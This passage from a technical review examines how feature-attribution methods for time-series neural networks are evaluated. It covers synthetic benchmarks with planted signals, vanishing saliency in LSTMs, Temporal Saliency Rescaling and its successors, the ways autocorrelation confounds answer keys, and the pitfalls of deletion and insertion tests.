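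However, in most cases, the methods with the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall against the mask. Either the fall in accuracy is a poor guide to whether a method found the signal, or the networks used only part of the signal the mask marks.

### The same data treated as an image

Most of these attribution methods became popular for images, so Ismail and colleagues also trained an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) on the windows as images. Its filters slide along both the time and variable axes, whereas a TCN's filters slide only along time and combine all the variables at each step. On Middle Box, the CNN's gradients were largest at cells that were informative in both time and variable. The TCN's gradients were larger at the informative time steps but spread across the variables.

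In a second comparison, the researchers gave a TCN the 784 pixels of each MNIST digit as one variable over 784 steps, two variables over 392 steps, or 28 variables over 28 steps. The saliency maps were readable with one variable and harder to interpret with two or 28. From this they conclude that the methods fail when the input mixes a time dimension with a variable dimension. They warn against treating every time series as an image, since this often reduces accuracy. The comparison consists of a few example maps, so it is only suggestive.

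Ismail and colleagues call the exact mathematical mechanism an open question, but the first layer of a TCN offers a partial explanation. If each filter covers a single time step, the gradient for variable i at time t is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{i,t}} = \sum_k w_{k,i}\,\delta_{k,t},$$

where S is the output, w is the weight that filter k gives to variable i, and δ is the gradient that reaches the filter from the later layers. Only δ changes with time, and all the variables share it. When δ is large at some step, every variable with a sizeable weight gets a high score there.

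Training could remove this effect in Middle Box by setting the weights of the noise variables to zero, although it might not. In Moving Box, it can't remove the effect this way if the block moves across the variables, because a variable that is noise in one sample can be signal in another. LSTMs and transformers normally combine the variables at each step in a similar way, which would explain why the problem appeared in all the architectures.

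This failure can't occur in a forecaster whose only inputs are the lags of one series, because it has no variable dimension. The benchmark's best-known result therefore applies mainly to models with many input series.

### Fading saliency in recurrent networks

The plain LSTM had a further problem. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) had already shown in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that gradients in an LSTM tend to highlight the last few time steps, regardless of where the signal is.

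An early input can affect the output only through the network's state h, which the network updates at every step. By the chain rule, the gradient for step t contains one factor for each later step up to the last one, T:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\; g_T\, g_{T-1} \cdots g_{t+1}\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t},$$

where the factor $g_i$ is the derivative of the state at step i with respect to the state one step earlier.

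An LSTM controls its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The paper argues that when the terms involving the weight matrices die out, each factor is approximately

$$g_i \approx o_i\,\bigl(1 - \tanh^2 c_i\bigr)\,f_i,$$

where c is the memory, o is the output gate and f is the forget gate, which sets how much of the old memory survives. All three terms are at most 1, so the product shrinks as the number of steps grows. This probably exaggerates the fade, because the memory itself passes from one step to the next multiplied only by f. The forget gate still makes a large difference. Over 50 steps, a gate of 0.99 preserves 61% of the gradient and a gate of 0.9 preserves 0.5%.

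With a forget gate of 0.9, the gradient falls to 0.35 of its original size after 10 steps and 0.08 after 24. An AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9 has the same values as its autocorrelations at lags 10 and 24. An analyst who sees importance scores decline smoothly from the most recent lags could easily mistake this for memory in the data, although the network's design alone can produce it. The two causes are difficult to separate in a trained network because training sets the gates, and a series with long memory may push them towards 1.

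To test for fading, Ismail and colleagues used windows of 100 variables over 100 steps, with white noise as the background and a block of informative cells early, in the middle or late. They measured the overlap between the saliency map and the size of the inputs on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Informative steps | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Accuracy with input-cell attention | Overlap with input-cell attention |
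| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The first row is weak evidence of an attribution error. The LSTM was barely better than guessing, so it had hardly learned to use the early block, and a map that omits the block could be faithful. The second row is much stronger evidence, because the network could not have reached 98.6% without using the middle block. All the overlaps are low partly because the measure also compares the map with the size of the noise, so even a perfect map would score below 1.

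A test on brain scans had a better control. The network had to tell from the activity of 360 brain regions whether a person was gambling or doing a memory task. Each sample contained 38 time steps of the task followed by 10 of rest. Networks trained on the rest period alone performed at chance, so those steps contained no usable information. Yet more than 70% of the LSTM's most salient inputs (the top 10%) came from the rest period, which made up 21% of the window. Removing these inputs reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs ranked highest by a network with input-cell attention reduced it by 6%.

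The gradient is calculated correctly in these cases. A small change in a late reading may move an LSTM's output more than the same change in an early one, but this sensitivity is a poor measure of how much each reading contributed to the classification.

At every step, input-cell attention gives the LSTM a weighted mixture of all the inputs so far, which creates a direct path from early inputs to the output. When the researchers added it only to the last ten steps, saliency lasted longer but still faded. The method requires training a different network, so it can't correct the attributions of an LSTM already in use.

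Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, later used the benchmark's code on five real data sets, including two on electricity demand. They placed each series early, midway or late in a longer window of random noise. The scores were again biased toward the latest time steps, and for the TCN and the transformer they again identified the right steps better than the right variables.

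Balestra and colleagues also checked whether the ranking of a series' time steps stayed the same when the series was moved, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical rankings. With integrated gradients on one of the electricity sets, the correlation was 0.85 for the LSTM, 0.06 for the TCN and 0.03 for the transformer. The LSTM's much higher correlation could come from fading rather than more reliable attributions, because a rule that always ranks later steps higher gives the same order wherever the series is placed.

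A forecaster can use the idea behind both controls by adding a few steps of pure noise to the end of every window and retraining the network. If the highest importance scores move to the noise, their position reflects the network's design rather than the series.

### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Since the methods found the right time steps but not the right variables, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their procedure, Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), works on top of any existing attribution method:

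1. Compute the ordinary saliency map for the window.
2. For each time step, set all the variables at that step to zero, recompute the whole map and add up the absolute changes. This gives the time-relevance score.
3. At each step whose score exceeds a threshold α, mask one variable at a time and again add up the changes in the map. This gives the variable's score, which is zero for the steps below the threshold.
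4. Multiply the two scores.

The text describes step 3 as masking a variable within a time step, but the algorithm's formula in the main paper sets that variable to zero at every time step. This can change the result. Suppose variable 1 matters only at time 1 and variable 2 only at time 2. If the second mask covers the whole series, both variables and both times get high scores, so all four combinations look important. Masking single cells identifies the correct two. In the conference supplement, Ismail and colleagues give the single-cell version and list masking a variable's whole series as a separate variant that takes less computation, so the formula in the main paper is probably a misprint.

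TSR measures how much masking an input changes the saliency map, not the model's output. Model A, a linear model that predicts 0.9 × lag 1, has a gradient of 0.9 for lag 1 and 0 for the other lag in every window. Masking never changes these gradients, so TSR with plain gradients gives both lags a score of zero, even though the model depends entirely on lag 1. TSR does work with integrated gradients. If lag 1 is 2, masking it changes the map by 1.8, and its final score is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24.

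The square appears because a single series has only one variable, so steps 2 and 3 apply the same mask. For a forecaster that uses only lags, the third step makes the high scores higher without changing the ranking.

The paper reports these results for TSR with gradients on a TCN, alongside three ordinary methods. Higher is better in every column except the last, which measures the area under the accuracy curve as cells are masked:

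| Layout and method | Precision-recall area | Precision area | Recall area | Accuracy area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle Box, gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.90 |
| Middle Box, DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.30 |
| Middle Box, SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.00 |
| Middle Box, TSR with gradient | 0.399 | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.20 |
| Moving Box, gradient | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.35 |
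| Moving Box, DeepSHAP | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.05 |
| Moving Box, SmoothGrad | 0.241 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.90 |
| Moving Box, TSR with gradient | 0.335 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.00 |

TSR ranks first on every measure in both layouts. It raises the gradient method's area under the precision-recall curve by 0.068 on Middle Box and by 0.110 on Moving Box.

These results are harder to judge in absolute terms because the published comparison omits the random control. Randomly shuffled importance scores have an expected precision about equal to the share of informative cells, which is above 0.35 in a normal box and below 0.10 in a small one. The paper doesn't specify which version the results come from. If it is the normal one, a precision area of 0.381 is barely better than chance. Random recall should average about 0.5 over the full range of d, and every recall area here is lower, so either the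 curves cover only part of the range or the rankings are worse than random on this measure.

The example maps improved for most combinations of method and network. Ismail and colleagues name SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, one of the Shapley approximations, as exceptions. Both add random noise to the input, and they suggest in the main paper that SmoothGrad's noise makes it a poor starting point for TSR.

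The improvement is expensive. With T time steps and N variables, the approximate number of saliency maps required is

$$T + T(1-\alpha)N,$$

where α now stands for the share of time steps that the second stage skips. For a 50 × 50 window, this is 2,550 maps with no skipping and 1,175 with α = 0.55. The cheaper variant, which masks whole time steps and whole variables, needs only T + N = 100, but it can't tell which variable mattered at which time.

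### What the results leave open about autocorrelation

Ismail and colleagues blame the failures on the mixing of time and variables, not on autocorrelation, and the pattern of errors supports this explanation. Autocorrelation should spread errors along time within a variable, but the benchmark's errors spread at the same time step across variables whose background series are independent. Most of the example maps also use a white-noise background, which has no autocorrelation.

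The design could not have shown that conditional Shapley values give credit to unused lags, because none of the ten methods fills in missing inputs with values that fit the known ones. The networks were also all classifiers, so the benchmark does not test which past values of a series a forecaster uses.

Comparing the white-noise and AR(1) results would not isolate the effect of ρ either. With ρ = 0.9 and noise of variance 1, the background has a long-run variance of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. The constant of 1 is then 0.44 standard deviations, and a single informative cell gives the right class 67% of the time, compared with 84% in white noise. The weaker signal could therefore explain any difference in the results. To isolate ρ, a test would raise it while holding the layout, the network and the variance fixed, much as Krell and colleagues did with their maps. The benchmark uses a single value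 of ρ, and its main summary pools the results by network and by method.

In their published reviews, the NeurIPS reviewers of *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) had raised similar concerns. One objected that most of the data sets in the submitted version were images with one axis relabelled as time, and that their correlations were unlike those of temporal data. This reviewer asked why the researchers had not used temporal processes or Gaussian processes, both of which appear in the published version. Another wanted guidance on choosing TSR's threshold. The meta-reviewer acknowledged that the results might not carry over to real data but liked the idea of the benchmark as a kind of "unit test", a small check that a software component must pass.

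### What later work kept and changed

The group released its code as *TS Interpretability Benchmark*. TSR is still in use. *TSR*, a documentation page from the German research centre FZI, describes a software wrapper that applies the rescaling by default.

Islam and Fox (2024), in *WinTSR*, kept the two-stage product but removed the underlying attribution method. Their version masks a time step and then a single cell, and measures the change in the model's output after each masking. This avoids the zero scores for linear models. It is also faster. For one transformer forecaster, TSR took 1,002 minutes on average and WinTSR took 6.3. Across all their experiments, WinTSR was 32 to 367 times faster.

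Islam and Fox also tested the methods on real data on electricity, traffic and hospital patients. These data have no planted ground truth, so they used deletion tests. WinTSR ranked first of eleven methods on all three data sets, and TSR ranked fourth, third and fifth. Plain occlusion of single cells came second every time, which suggests that the rescaling adds less than the choice to measure changes in the output. With a single series, the WinTSR score is the occlusion score squared, apart from a rescaling of the time scores.

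Other researchers also used synthetic data but replaced the constant with more varied signals. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) uses the FreqShapes data set, where the informative parts are peaks. In its example maps, integrated gradients marks much larger areas than the peaks. *TimeSliver* (2026) also scores attributions against known locations in synthetic data, but its mask marks only time steps, so it can't detect the confusion between variables that the 2020 benchmark found. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) scores the same attributions both against the mask and by altering inputs, as Ismail and colleagues did.

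Until recently, each group wrote its own generator for such data. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a shared Python package that adds a local signal to a background and records the signal's position as a mask. In its main example, both classes contain a signal at a random position, and the network has to distinguish a single pulse from a burst of oscillation. This is harder than detecting whether a block of cells is shifted up or down.

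The package also replaces the weighted measures of 2020 with standard ones. Its precision-recall area counts every cell in the mask as a positive, so a method is penalized for giving an informative cell a score of zero. Another measure, the share of total attribution that falls inside the mask, equals the 2020 precision at d = 100%. Baer includes red noise, which is autocorrelated, and random walks among the backgrounds, so a researcher could run the missing experiment on ρ without first building a generator.

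## What planted ground truth can and cannot show

A mask marks where researchers planted the signal in their data, whereas a faithful attribution shows which inputs a trained model uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, treat these as two kinds of ground truth, one based on the process that generated the data and the other on the model's behaviour, including any spurious correlations it relies on. Benchmarks with planted signals use the mask as a substitute for the model's behaviour, which is valid only if the model uses all the cells that the researchers altered and no others.

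### High accuracy doesn't settle it

The usual argument for the substitution is that the model is accurate. If the planted signal is the only difference between the classes and a network classifies almost every window correctly, it has probably relied on that signal. Baer states this assumption explicitly. Ismail and colleagues seem to share it, because they expected saliency maps to highlight only informative cells once a network had classified the examples correctly, but they note that a network may not need every informative cell.

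A network may need very few of the shifted cells, since in white noise the average of four is enough to pass the benchmark's accuracy threshold of 95%. If a network used only four of 900 such cells, a faithful attribution would give the other 896 a score of zero. By a measure that counts missed cells, that attribution would have found less than 1% of the signal. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which deep networks did not necessarily use the important features built into synthetic data.

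A network can also use information outside the mask. Baer warns that the generation process may leave unintended differences between the classes, which a network can use as a shortcut. The main example for xaitimesynth, Baer's package, may contain such a difference. Each series has 100 steps of white noise, with either a pulse of height 3 or an oscillation of amplitude 3 added to 30 of them, and the code then standardises the data. Suppose it standardises each series separately, and the pulse averages half its peak height. The pulse then raises the series mean by 0.45, so subtracting the mean lowers the 70 steps outside the mask by the same amount. The oscillation doesn't change the mean, because it completes three full cycles and averages zero. The average of those 70 steps varies by only about 0.07 by chance, so a network could use them to identify the class almost every time. Standardising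 the background before adding the signal would avoid this.

### A shifted block in an autocorrelated series

Even without a shortcut, the best classifier may rely heavily on cells outside the mask. The following calculation, which Ismail and colleagues did not publish, applies the standard formula for a linear classifier to their recipe.

Take one variable with an AR(1) background and noise of variance 1, in a window of 50 equally spaced steps. Positive windows have 1 added to a fixed block of 30 consecutive steps, and negative windows have 1 subtracted. The block lies away from the ends of the window. Let m be the list of shifts, which is 1 inside the block and 0 outside, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the background. The best linear weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹m, and with normally distributed noise no nonlinear classifier can do better. For an AR(1) process, Σ⁻¹ links each step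 only to its two neighbours, so away from the ends of the window the weights are

$$w_t = (1+\rho^2)\,m_t - \rho\,(m_{t-1} + m_{t+1}).$$

This gives four kinds of step:

| Position | Formula | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First and last shifted steps | 1 − ρ + ρ² | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| The 28 shifted steps between them | (1 − ρ)² | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| The step just outside each end | −ρ | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
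| All other steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In white noise, the classifier weights exactly the planted steps. With ρ = 0.9, it almost ignores the inside of the block and compares the values on either side of each edge. A slowly wandering series often stays high for 30 steps without any planted signal, so the height of the block is weak evidence compared with the jumps at its two ends. The steps just outside the block are suppressors, meaning that they carry no signal but help the classifier cancel the background noise in neighbouring steps.

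The gradient of a linear classifier equals its weights in every window, so here it is perfectly faithful. Its precision against the planted mask, counting all the saliency, is

$$\frac{2(0.91) + 28(0.01)}{2(0.91) + 28(0.01) + 2(0.9)} = \frac{2.10}{3.90} = 0.54.$$

The precision is 0.89 with ρ = 0.5 and 1 with ρ = 0. Randomly shuffled scores would average 0.60, because 30 of the 50 steps carry the signal. A perfectly faithful map does worse than a random one by this measure.

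Other measures in xaitimesynth are more lenient. Of the 30 steps with the largest weights, 28 lie inside the mask, a rank accuracy of 0.93. The area under the ROC curve, the chance that a step inside the mask outranks one outside it, is 0.91. The map also passes the "pointing game", which checks only whether the highest score is inside the mask. Two steps outside the block hold 46% of the total weight, but they barely affect these measures.

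A network would gain little from finding the edges in the benchmark, because many variables carry the signal. With 30 independent shifted variables, which make up 36% of the window, adding up the shifted cells already gives the right class 99.98% of the time. If only one variable carried the signal, adding up its 30 shifted values would give the right class 74% of the time, compared with 93% for the best weights, so finding the edges would help much more. In the benchmark, the summing classifier and the edge-based one would both pass the 95% threshold, but their faithful gradients would have precisions of 1 and 0.54, respectively.

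A trained network may not find the edge-based solution. If a linear classifier starts with its weights at zero and trains on logistic loss, its first update points along the difference between the class averages, which is exactly the planted block. The edges become prominent only with further training, and by then there may be little error left to reduce. A real network could therefore end up close to either solution or between them. Without knowing which, an evaluator can't tell whether low precision comes from the attribution method.

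*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) offers a partial check. It trained image models to rely on planted spurious signals, then added the signal to inputs that lacked it and recorded the probability that the model assigned to the class associated with the signal. The equivalent for the shifted block is to add 2 to the 30 steps of a negative window and see whether the prediction changes to positive. A network that had learned a shortcut elsewhere would probably fail. But a classifier that sums the block and one that compares its edges would usually both pass, so the check shows that a model responds to the signal but not which cells it uses.

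### Answer keys based on the generating process

Many studies since FIT have used data, including "switching-feature" versions, in which a hidden state changes over time and selects the variable that determines the label. The answer key marks that variable at each time step. This accurately records how the labels were generated, but a model isn't given the state and has to infer it from the inputs.

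Suppose variable 1 determines the label in one state and variable 2 in the other, and earlier readings suggest an 80% chance of the first state. The best prediction then weights the rule for variable 1 by 0.8 and the rule for variable 2 by 0.2. If the two rules are equally steep at the current values, a faithful gradient credits the variables in a ratio of four to one. It should also credit the earlier readings used to infer the state. Under the answer key, the credit for variable 2 and for the earlier readings counts as error. A method that gave all the credit to variable 1 would get a perfect score, even though it misrepresented the best possible model.

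Regression benchmarks can provide the sign and size of each input's true contribution, whereas a mask only marks inputs as informative or not. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) built the benchmark that Krell and colleagues later extended. In both versions, the target F is a sum of one function per map cell, and a cell's true contribution in each map is the value of its function.

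The planted ground truth still describes F, not the network. Mamalakis and colleagues say that using it is fair only if the network approximates F very closely, which is why they generated a million maps. Their network explained just over 99% of the variance in the test data, but the best attribution methods, including integrated gradients and occlusion, had an average correlation of only about 0.8 with the true contributions.

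Each cell's function in F equals zero when its input is zero. If the network had learned F exactly, setting a cell to zero would therefore remove exactly that cell's contribution from the output, and occlusion would have a correlation of 1 with the answer key. The actual correlation is lower, so the network must differ from F, either on the original maps or on maps with one cell set to zero.

When inputs are correlated, such differences can have little effect on the accuracy score. Suppose a map consists of many independent pairs of cells, and the two cells in each pair have a correlation of 0.97. Every cell has a true weight of 1, but the network gives one cell in each pair a weight of 1.75 and the other a weight of 0.25. The network would still explain 99.1% of the variance, because the two cells nearly always have similar values. The correlation between its contributions and the true ones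 would be 0.80. The real network may have gone wrong in a different way, but this example shows that 99% accuracy and a correlation of 0.8 can occur together even when the attribution method makes no error.

Mamalakis and colleagues also fitted a linear regression, which explained 65% of the variance. For this model, the product of each input and its gradient had an average correlation of about 0.55 with the answer key, compared with about 0.8 for the network. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, this product is the exact contribution of each input. The attribution was therefore perfectly faithful to the regression, and the correlation fell below 1 only because the regression differs from F.

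Making a model even more accurate may not close the gap. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. The network predicts the three variables a quarter of a time unit ahead from their current values, and its predictions explain 99.99% of the variance in the test data. Higgs and colleagues computed reference sensitivities and contributions directly from the equations and found that the network's attribution scores could differ most from these references where its forecasts were best.

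A possible reason is that the system's states lie on a thin, butterfly-shaped surface. The network can learn from its training data how the forecast changes along the surface, but the data contain little information about changes that leave it. A gradient measures sensitivity to both kinds of change. The result is a reason for caution when using a model to learn physics, but it doesn't by itself show that the attribution methods misrepresented the network.

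### Answer keys taken from the model

The safest way to test whether an explanation shows what a model uses is to compare it with ground truth taken from the model itself. This is easy for a linear autoregressive model, because its coefficients show which lags it uses and how strongly. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues for this approach in general. When the ground truth comes from the explained model, any mismatch is an error in the explanation. The paper also notes two limitations: each class of models needs its own definition of the correct scores, and researchers developed the explanation methods mainly for black-box models. A method that works on a linear forecaster could still fail on a recurrent network.

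The ground truth has to come from the coefficients of the model under test, which may differ from those of the process that generated the series. For example, Cardenas and colleagues also generated a series from an ARMA model, which adds past noise terms to the three-lag equation of their first simulation. Their automatic procedure selected a model with five autoregressive terms instead of three, so lags 4 and 5 could no longer be assumed to be unused inputs.

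Past noise terms also make the zeros in an equation misleading. Consider this simpler series:

$$y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + e_t + 0.4\,e_{t-1}.$$

The equation mentions only one past value. But a forecaster can't observe the last noise term and has to reconstruct it from earlier values, so the best forecast is

$$\hat{y}_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} - 0.36\,y_{t-2} + 0.144\,y_{t-3} - \cdots$$

The best forecaster uses lag 2 even though that lag is missing from the first equation, so an answer key that gave lag 2 a zero would be wrong for that forecaster. Cardenas and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing their scores with the second kind of equation. One of their two measures followed that equation's pattern more closely than the other.

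*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* makes the same distinction in its proposed evaluation protocol. The protocol compares an explanation with the dependencies the model has learned and counts the links the explanation adds or misses. For a linear model with several series and known coefficients, these dependencies are known by construction. For a model that is too complex to read, the protocol uses the generating process as the target instead, and the paper acknowledges that this mixes the model's errors with the explanation's.

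Miró-Nicolau and colleagues try to obtain ground truth for feature importance in a black-box model by altering its input. They reduce synthetic images of birds to silhouettes and record the distance from the centre of each silhouette to each point on its outline, which gives a series of up to 1,251 steps. To find the true importance of a wing, they remove it from the image, redraw the outline and measure the change in the classifier's output. The classifier's average F1 score was only 0.63, but they argue that this doesn't invalidate the test, because the ground truth describes whatever the model learned.

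The argument is sound for accuracy, and removing a real part is a more natural change than setting 100 steps to zero. But removing the wing may affect more than its own steps, because the outline usually changes length and later points move to different positions in the series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues keep the centre fixed and say that this preserves the alignment, but it preserves only the distances from the centre. Part of the change in output could therefore come from the shift in position.

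The definition also favours occlusion, which likewise removes one part at a time. Suppose a model recognises a species if it finds either of two features. When both are present, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so both get a true importance of zero, while Shapley values would give each half of the credit. An answer key based on removing one part at a time shows how the model responds to that removal, but it can't show that occlusion is a better definition of importance than the Shapley value.

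### A test that isolates autocorrelation

None of these designs shows by itself how much autocorrelation distorts an attribution. Training a new model for each data set changes the model along with the data. A cleaner test would keep the model fixed and change only the series:

1. Write down a few forecasters with known coefficients, including some zeros, and never retrain them.
2. Generate AR(1) series with ρ rising from 0 to 0.95. Set the noise variance to 1 − ρ², so that the variance of the series stays at 1.
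3. Apply each attribution method to many windows at every value of ρ.
4. Record the score given to the unused lags and the score lost by the used ones, both relative to the scores at ρ = 0.

The model uses the same lags throughout, so any change in a score reflects the way the method handles the data. For Shapley values, one can calculate part of the result in advance. For the earlier three-lag example, in which the model outputs lag 1 and all three values equal 1, the scores are:

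| ρ | Lag 1, interventional | Lag 1, conditional | Both unused lags, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

An estimator that claims to compute either kind of value should reproduce its column, which makes the linear case a useful check of software.

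Permutation needs an extra precaution because its scores depend on what the error is measured against. If a fixed model predicts 0.9 × lag 1, shuffling lag 1 raises its mean squared error against the real next value by 1.8ρ. The increase is zero at ρ = 0 and 1.62 at ρ = 0.9, although the model uses lag 1 equally in both cases. Measuring the error against the model's original forecast instead gives an increase of 1.62 at every ρ.

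The test should also include nonlinear models, because a linear one can't reveal the problems caused by off-distribution inputs. It could use the fault detector that raises an alarm when lags 1 and 2 differ by more than 1.5, with lag 3 as an unused input. As ρ rises, its alarms become rare on real windows but stay just as frequent on windows with lag 2 permuted. The test would show how quickly a method's scores for lags 1 and 2 come to depend on windows the series would almost never produce.

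A second version of the test could train new networks at each ρ. If the scores change much more in that version, most of the extra variation comes from what the networks learn.

No published study appears to run the fixed-model test on the lags of a time series, but several contain parts of it. Taufiq and colleagues examined a fixed model at two levels of correlation, though its inputs were not lags. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* uses fixed models and an unused lag, but doesn't raise the autocorrelation in steps. Krell and colleagues raised the correlation in steps, but they trained new networks each time to see when the assumption that a network matches F fails. Their experiment is therefore a spatial counterpart of the second version.

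## Testing attributions by deleting inputs

For real data, the correct attribution is rarely known. Nobody who trains a forecaster on electricity demand, for example, knows in advance which of the last 48 hours the model will use. Researchers therefore test attributions on the model itself, by replacing the highest-ranked inputs and measuring how far the prediction changes.

### How deletion and insertion tests work

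A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the time steps by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked step with a neutral value, such as the series mean, and record the model's output.
3. Continue down the ranking, one step or one small group at a time.
4. Compare the resulting curve with the curve for a random order.

An insertion test starts from a fully replaced window and restores the real values, highest-ranked first. If the ranking is good, the original output should return quickly. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) combine this test with the deletion test for classifiers by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. They take replacement values from the average series of the class that is least like the predicted class, according to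 the model.

The degradation score compares the ranking with its own reverse:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\,(L_i - M_i).$$

Here $M_i$ is the probability of the originally predicted class after replacing the i highest-ranked steps, and $L_i$ is the same probability after replacing the i lowest-ranked steps. The score runs from −1 to 1. A random ranking scores about 0, and a negative score means that the low-ranked steps affect the model's prediction more than the high-ranked ones.

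The same formula works for a forecaster if its output is used instead of the probability. Suppose a model takes three lags as input and outputs the value of lag 1. Every lag equals 1, and the replacement value is 0. If lag 1 is ranked first, the output after each replacement is 0, 0, 0 in ranked order and 1, 1, 0 in reverse order. The degradation score is 2/3, the highest possible for this model.

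### Curves that fall because of jumps

In an autocorrelated series, a replaced step usually differs sharply from its neighbours, which makes the window an off-distribution input. A detector that responds to jumps anywhere in the window may then change its output whichever step the test replaces. The deletion curve then falls steeply, so even a random ranking looks excellent.

*Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas, 2022) showed that the usual test misleads in this way on time series unless it also includes the low-ranked steps. In a later example from the same group, one or two replacements reduced the probability of the predicted class from 1 to 0, whether they were made in ranked or reverse order.

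The number of jumps also depends on the shape of the attribution. Replacing 300 randomly chosen steps out of 1,000 puts a replaced value next to an original one in about 420 places, while replacing a single block of 300 steps does so in at most two. An attribution with scattered peaks can therefore make the curve fall faster than a smooth attribution does, even when the smooth attribution is more faithful.

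This might explain part of a result in *Signal or noise?*, which tested twelve attribution methods on networks that classify electrocardiograms. It measured performance on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Altering the 30% of the input that SmoothGrad scored highest reduced performance to about 0.50. Doing the same with GradCAM, which gives smooth maps because it scores a convolutional network's coarse internal features, reduced it only to 0.92. GradCAM looks like the worst method by this test. But Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) rank it among the best for convolutional networks in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, which also counts the effect of altering the lowest-scored inputs first.

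They use two measures. The Decaying Degradation Score gives more weight to the first replacements, where the steps at the two ends of the ranking should differ most:

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (L_i - M_i)\left(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\right)^3.$$

They divide this by its largest possible value, so that it lies between −1 and 1. The Perturbation Effect Size (PES) measures how consistently the ranking works across a data set:

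$$\text{PES} = \frac{\#(\text{DDS} > 0) - \#(\text{DDS} < 0)}{\#\,\text{series}}.$$

If 80 of 100 series have a positive DDS and 20 a negative one, the PES is 0.6. An average alone could hide the 20 series on which the ranking fails.

Šimić and colleagues tested five data sets, five types of network, twelve attribution methods and 23 ways of replacing values. They combined the two measures into one score, which varied greatly with the choice of replacement. For one network trained on engine recordings, the highest score of any attribution method was 0.45 when the replacement repeated the last value before the gap, 0.40 with zeros, 0.23 with random noise and 0 with values 100 times larger than any in the series. On an untrained network, no combination scored above 0.006, which is a check that the measure doesn't give high scores to noise.

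No replacement worked best in every case. Even on the same electrocardiogram data, zeros worked best for one convolutional network and a copy of the preceding stretch worked best for another. Šimić and colleagues therefore recommend using several replacements and giving more weight to a replacement if at least one attribution method scores well with it.

Occlusion came first in their overall ranking, partly because the design of the deletion test favors it. Both methods replace inputs and record the change in output.

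### Information that survives deletion

A replacement that avoids jumps has the opposite problem: it restores much of the information the test was meant to remove. With ρ = 0.9, a step's two neighbours explain about 89.5% of its variance. Suppose a model outputs lag 2 of such a series. Replacing lag 2 with the mean changes the output by 1 in mean square, but replacing it with the best estimate from its neighbours changes it by only 0.105. The deletion curve therefore starts nearly flat, even though the ranking is correct.

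The curve falls further when the test also deletes the neighbours of lag 2. The mean squared change rises to 0.19 when lag 1 is also missing, and to 0.34 when lag 3 is missing as well. The model uses neither lag. They appear to matter only because their values helped fill in the missing lag 2, much as conditional Shapley values give credit to unused lags.

Retraining the model after each deletion, as Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed, has the same effect. Replacing lag 1 with the mean raises model A's error from 0.19 to 1 if the model stays fixed, but only to 0.34 if the model is retrained, because it switches to lag 2. For a forecast twelve steps ahead, the error rises from 0.920 to 1 with a fixed model but only to 0.935 after retraining. Retraining therefore measures the information that only the deleted lag provides, which can be close to nothing even if the original model used no other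 lag.

A retrained network may also learn the class from the pattern of deleted inputs, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity*. If an attribution method tends to mark early steps as important for one class and late steps for another, the network can tell the classes apart by which steps were set to zero.

*TimeSliver* uses a version of retraining that keeps only the top-ranked steps and sets the rest to zero in both the training and test data. The researchers retrained four types of network at each level of masking and computed the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better:

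| Ranking | Audio | Brain waves | Engine faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 67.9 | 62.7 | 73.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 63.7 | 83.2 | 93.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 72.3 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| TimeSliver | 74.3 | 84.0 | 93.9 |

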